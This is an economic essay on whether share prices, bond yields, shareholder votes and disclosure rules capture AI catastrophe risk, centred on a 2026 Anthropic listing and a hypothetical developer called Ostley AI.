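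The gain soon disappeared. The shares traded around $86 on the second day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*) and fell below the $83 offer price on November 24 (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). An analyst called this "the real price discovery", while three brokerages remained positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By December 4 the shares were at about $120, 45 percent above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

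Nobody can tell from these prices whether investors allowed for a catastrophe. Suppose they discount future profits at 8 percent a year, expect no growth, and see a 1 percent chance each year that a disaster wipes out the company. They would pay $83 for a share that would be worth about $93 without the danger. Investors who had never read the risk factors could also pay $83 if they expected profits to be 11 percent lower. The shares fell by more than that $10 difference in the three trading days after their first close. Expected growth would widen the gap, but nobody can observe that expectation either.

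A proper test of whether investors acted on Anthropic's catastrophe warning would need a company with the same business but without the risk. SpaceX is the nearest listed company, but it also launches rockets, so it is a poor match. Researchers also can't compare Anthropic's share price before and after the warning, because the shares were not trading when the prospectus came out.

The warning was also not new. In 2023, Amodei had publicly estimated the odds of a catastrophe, and in September 2026 Semafor was already joking about extinction as a risk factor. Share prices respond to new information, so even investors who cared a great deal about extinction might not have reacted to another warning.

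Anthropic's decision to delay its next model looks like a better test, because investors learned something new about the company while its shares were trading. The shares rose roughly 7 percent at the open on November 30 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45 (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*), although a delay costs money and investors who cared only about profit might have sold.

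정 partly credits the safety measures, but also mentions bargain hunters who bought after the previous week's fall. Alphabet rose 7.4 percent that day. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have persuaded some investors that its technology was more advanced than they had thought. At most, we can conclude that a six-week delay for safety did not obviously frighten shareholders.

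### Why shareholders may ignore a catastrophe

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Suppose Ostley AI, an invented developer, is worth $100 billion and has no debt. One of its models causes $1 trillion of harm, and courts hold Ostley responsible for all of it. The shares become worthless, and victims receive at most $100 billion, which leaves at least $900 billion of harm uncompensated.

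Suppose Ostley could earn an extra $3 billion by releasing the model early, but doing so would add one percentage point to the chance of the disaster.

| | Shareholders | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | +$3 billion | None | +$3 billion |
| Extra expected harm | −$1 billion | −$9 billion | −$10 billion |
| Net effect | +$2 billion | −$9 billion | −$7 billion |

If Ostley disclosed every number in this table, its shareholders would still want the early release. They would price the risk correctly, but that price would include only a tenth of the harm. They would also have no financial reason to care whether the disaster cost $200 billion or $1 trillion.

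Victims might not even receive the $100 billion. In a US bankruptcy, people with injury claims normally share what is left with unsecured lenders and suppliers. Anthropic told investors it had $6.2 billion of debt and had signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to KSL. If it failed, some of the suppliers in those deals would have claims alongside the victims.

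Limited liability appears to change how companies behave. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021) found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent relative to others. Pollution is frequent and regulators watch it, so limited liability could have a larger or smaller effect on the risk of rare disasters.

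Investors have even less reason to act on a disclosed risk of human extinction (see the section on materiality). *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) puts the return on both shares and bonds at minus 100 percent if humanity goes extinct.

Some people may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy richer but leaves ordinary households with a smaller portion of it. Households buy AI shares as partial insurance, since the shares pay off when their other income falls. With a 1 percent chance of such a leap each period, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Extinction risk narrows the gap because a payout is worthless to households that don't survive. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen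 acknowledges that one of its later propositions is wrong as stated. The paper is also theoretical and does not test actual prices. Still, it shows why a high share price is not evidence that investors dismissed the warnings.

### Investors with more to lose

A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has more reason to worry than someone who owns only Ostley. Suppose a fund holds 5 percent of every listed company, and listed companies other than Ostley suffer $400 billion of the $1 trillion harm. Those companies recover a tenth of that from Ostley, leaving them with a net loss of $360 billion. The fund loses $5 billion on its Ostley shares and $18 billion on its other shares.

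The early release would bring the fund $150 million, its 5 percent of the extra profit. But the extra percentage point of risk would cost it $230 million on average, so it should oppose the release. If other listed companies suffered less than about $220 billion of the harm, the fund would gain from the release and should support it. In a similar argument about climate change, Condon (2020) reasoned that diversified investors should want oil companies to cut emissions even if that lowers those companies' profits.

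Blocking the release would save the fund $80 million, but the fund's manager would get very little of that benefit. If the manager charges a yearly fee of 0.03 percent of assets, the saving adds $24,000 a year to the manager's income, less than the cost of one analyst. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue that index fund managers therefore spend too little on overseeing companies and defer too readily to executives. The fund also has no financial reason to count deaths and injuries except through their effect on companies.

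Lenders should pay closer attention than shareholders to unlikely disasters, because they lose money if the company fails but earn no more than their interest if it succeeds. If a lender expected to recover half its money after a default, one extra percentage point of default risk each year would justify about half a point more interest. On Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt, that is only $31 million a year. KSL reports that AI companies' huge spending has scared lenders and helped push up borrowing rates. Lenders therefore respond to some AI risks, but this doesn't show that they respond to the risk of catastrophe.

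Insurers and business customers also read filings, but a hospital choosing an AI supplier would learn little from them if every supplier said in the same words that its safeguards were incomplete.

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring a danger central to the business. In 2019 its highest court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case in 2021 for $237.5 million after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

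Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors mean its directors could hardly claim they didn't know about the dangers. That gives them a reason to set up committees, ask for reports and record what they did. But shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee these risks must prove bad faith, which is very hard, and when Boeing's directors settled such a suit, insurers paid. These suits also come after the disaster, and any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

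### How shareholders have voted

Investors can also vote on proposals asking a company to report on its use of AI, and some have attracted a lot of support. In 2024, about 37.5 percent of votes at Apple backed a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and a similar proposal at Netflix won about 43 percent. That December, about 36 percent of votes at Microsoft backed a report on how it obtains data for training AI.

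In 2025 Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the risks of using improperly obtained data in AI, and Amazon's rejected one for stronger board oversight of AI, both by wide margins. Apart from the oversight proposal, these votes had little to do with tail risk and mostly concerned copyright, privacy and ethics. Even the 43 percent support at Netflix is therefore not evidence that investors want to know about catastrophe risk.

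The 2026 proxy season is a poor guide to investors' views because companies could keep shareholder proposals off the ballot without an opinion from SEC staff. The staff announced in November 2025 that they would stop reviewing most companies' requests to leave proposals out, though a company that omitted one still risked a lawsuit.

Founders' control also distorts shareholder vote results. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes would fail even if it won every other vote. A proposal that won 16 percent of the total without his votes would have the support of about two-fifths of the votes he does not control.

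Under current rules, someone who bought Anthropic shares in the offering must hold at least $25,000 worth for a year before submitting a shareholder proposal, so the first realistic opportunity for a vote is the 2028 annual meeting. The SEC may have abolished the federal rule on shareholder proposals by then. Even a successful proposal is normally only advice to the board, and DMNews reports that Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business nor political pressure".

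### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates may be a better place than share prices to look for fear of extinction. People have less reason to save for retirement if they expect to be dead in 20 years, or if they expect AI to make them much richer. When people save less, borrowers must pay more to attract money. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that expecting either outcome should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

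A standard version of the relationship is r ≈ ρ + g/σ + m, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth, σ is their willingness to shift spending between years, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. The paper's estimates of 1/σ for many countries average about 0.5. With impatience of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 2 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, would instead raise it to 16 percent.

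The ten-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. In an online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Investors' beliefs about AI catastrophe would show up clearly in interest rates only if they were strong. If investors shared Hubinger's view that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, ten-year rates should be about one percentage point higher. If they shared the median expert's view that there is a 2 percent chance that an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the effect would be less than a tenth of a point, too small to distinguish from the effects of other events. Real rates jumped after the US tariffs of April 2025 and again after the start of the US-Iran war, according to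 Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026).

To separate AI from other news, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 15 major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, finds that the fall was concentrated in longer-term bonds.

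Under the paper's simple model, the average release either lowered investors' growth forecasts or cut the yearly chance they assigned to "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (unlimited abundance) by about 0.13 percentage points. Bond prices cannot separate doom from bliss, because money would stop mattering after either one. Taken literally, 15 cuts of that size add up to about 2 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2 percent. That seems high for 2023, and lower growth forecasts or unrelated news are more likely explanations for much of the fall in bond yields.

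Other economists dispute the basic theory. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI lifts growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If Maresca is right, low rates are not evidence that investors expect little from AI.

Even a perfect reading of interest rates would not help discipline a particular developer. Fear of extinction would raise borrowing costs for bakeries and airlines as much as for Anthropic, so a developer that made its models safer would receive almost none of the benefit.

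### The penalty for candour

Companies also have a reason to disclose less than they know. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A victim suing for negligence must usually show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a company filing that describes the harm in detail would be strong evidence of this.

Suppose Ostley faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 billion claim. If describing a candid scenario in its annual report raised the victims' chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent, publishing it would cost Ostley an average of $40 million a year, while a vague sentence would cost almost nothing. A rule that required candour without changing this incentive might mostly produce disclosures that are longer but still vague.

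Candour also draws political criticism. Warren quoted Anthropic's own words in calling for the SEC to act, and the investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, said the listing "must be paused" until someone had investigated a departing researcher's claims, according to DMNews. A developer whose staff kept quiet would have given its critics less to quote. Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that the prospectus played down the danger.

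US rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, partly because owners might otherwise leave the hazard in place. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil damages suits. Congress could likewise bar victims from using the catastrophe scenarios a developer must disclose as evidence of negligence.

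That would protect more than the climate rule's safe harbour, which covered only investors' claims. But it would weaken victims' cases, which are one of the few things that make a catastrophe costly to the developer. A narrower version could protect the scenario itself while still letting victims use test results and internal emails.

### Readers who are not investors

Supporters of disclosure can argue that other readers matter more than investors. The extinction warning was not new, but once it appeared in a securities filing, journalists, senators and state officials treated it as an official admission. Warren's letter and the state officials' request for a report on delays followed within weeks. Mine owners' injury rates also fell after Congress required them to include already public safety records in their financial reports.

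Employees may be the readers best able to check a filing, because they can compare it with what they see at work. Suppose Ostley writes that an outside laboratory tested every model before release, and an Ostley researcher knows that the company skipped two of them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so the researcher would have a financial as well as a moral reason to report the lie. Skilled researchers can also threaten to leave, which may worry a developer more than the sale of a few million shares.

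Voters have less power than shareholders over any one company, but they would bear much of the $900 billion that Ostley's owners could ignore, and they can elect people who will regulate the company. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.
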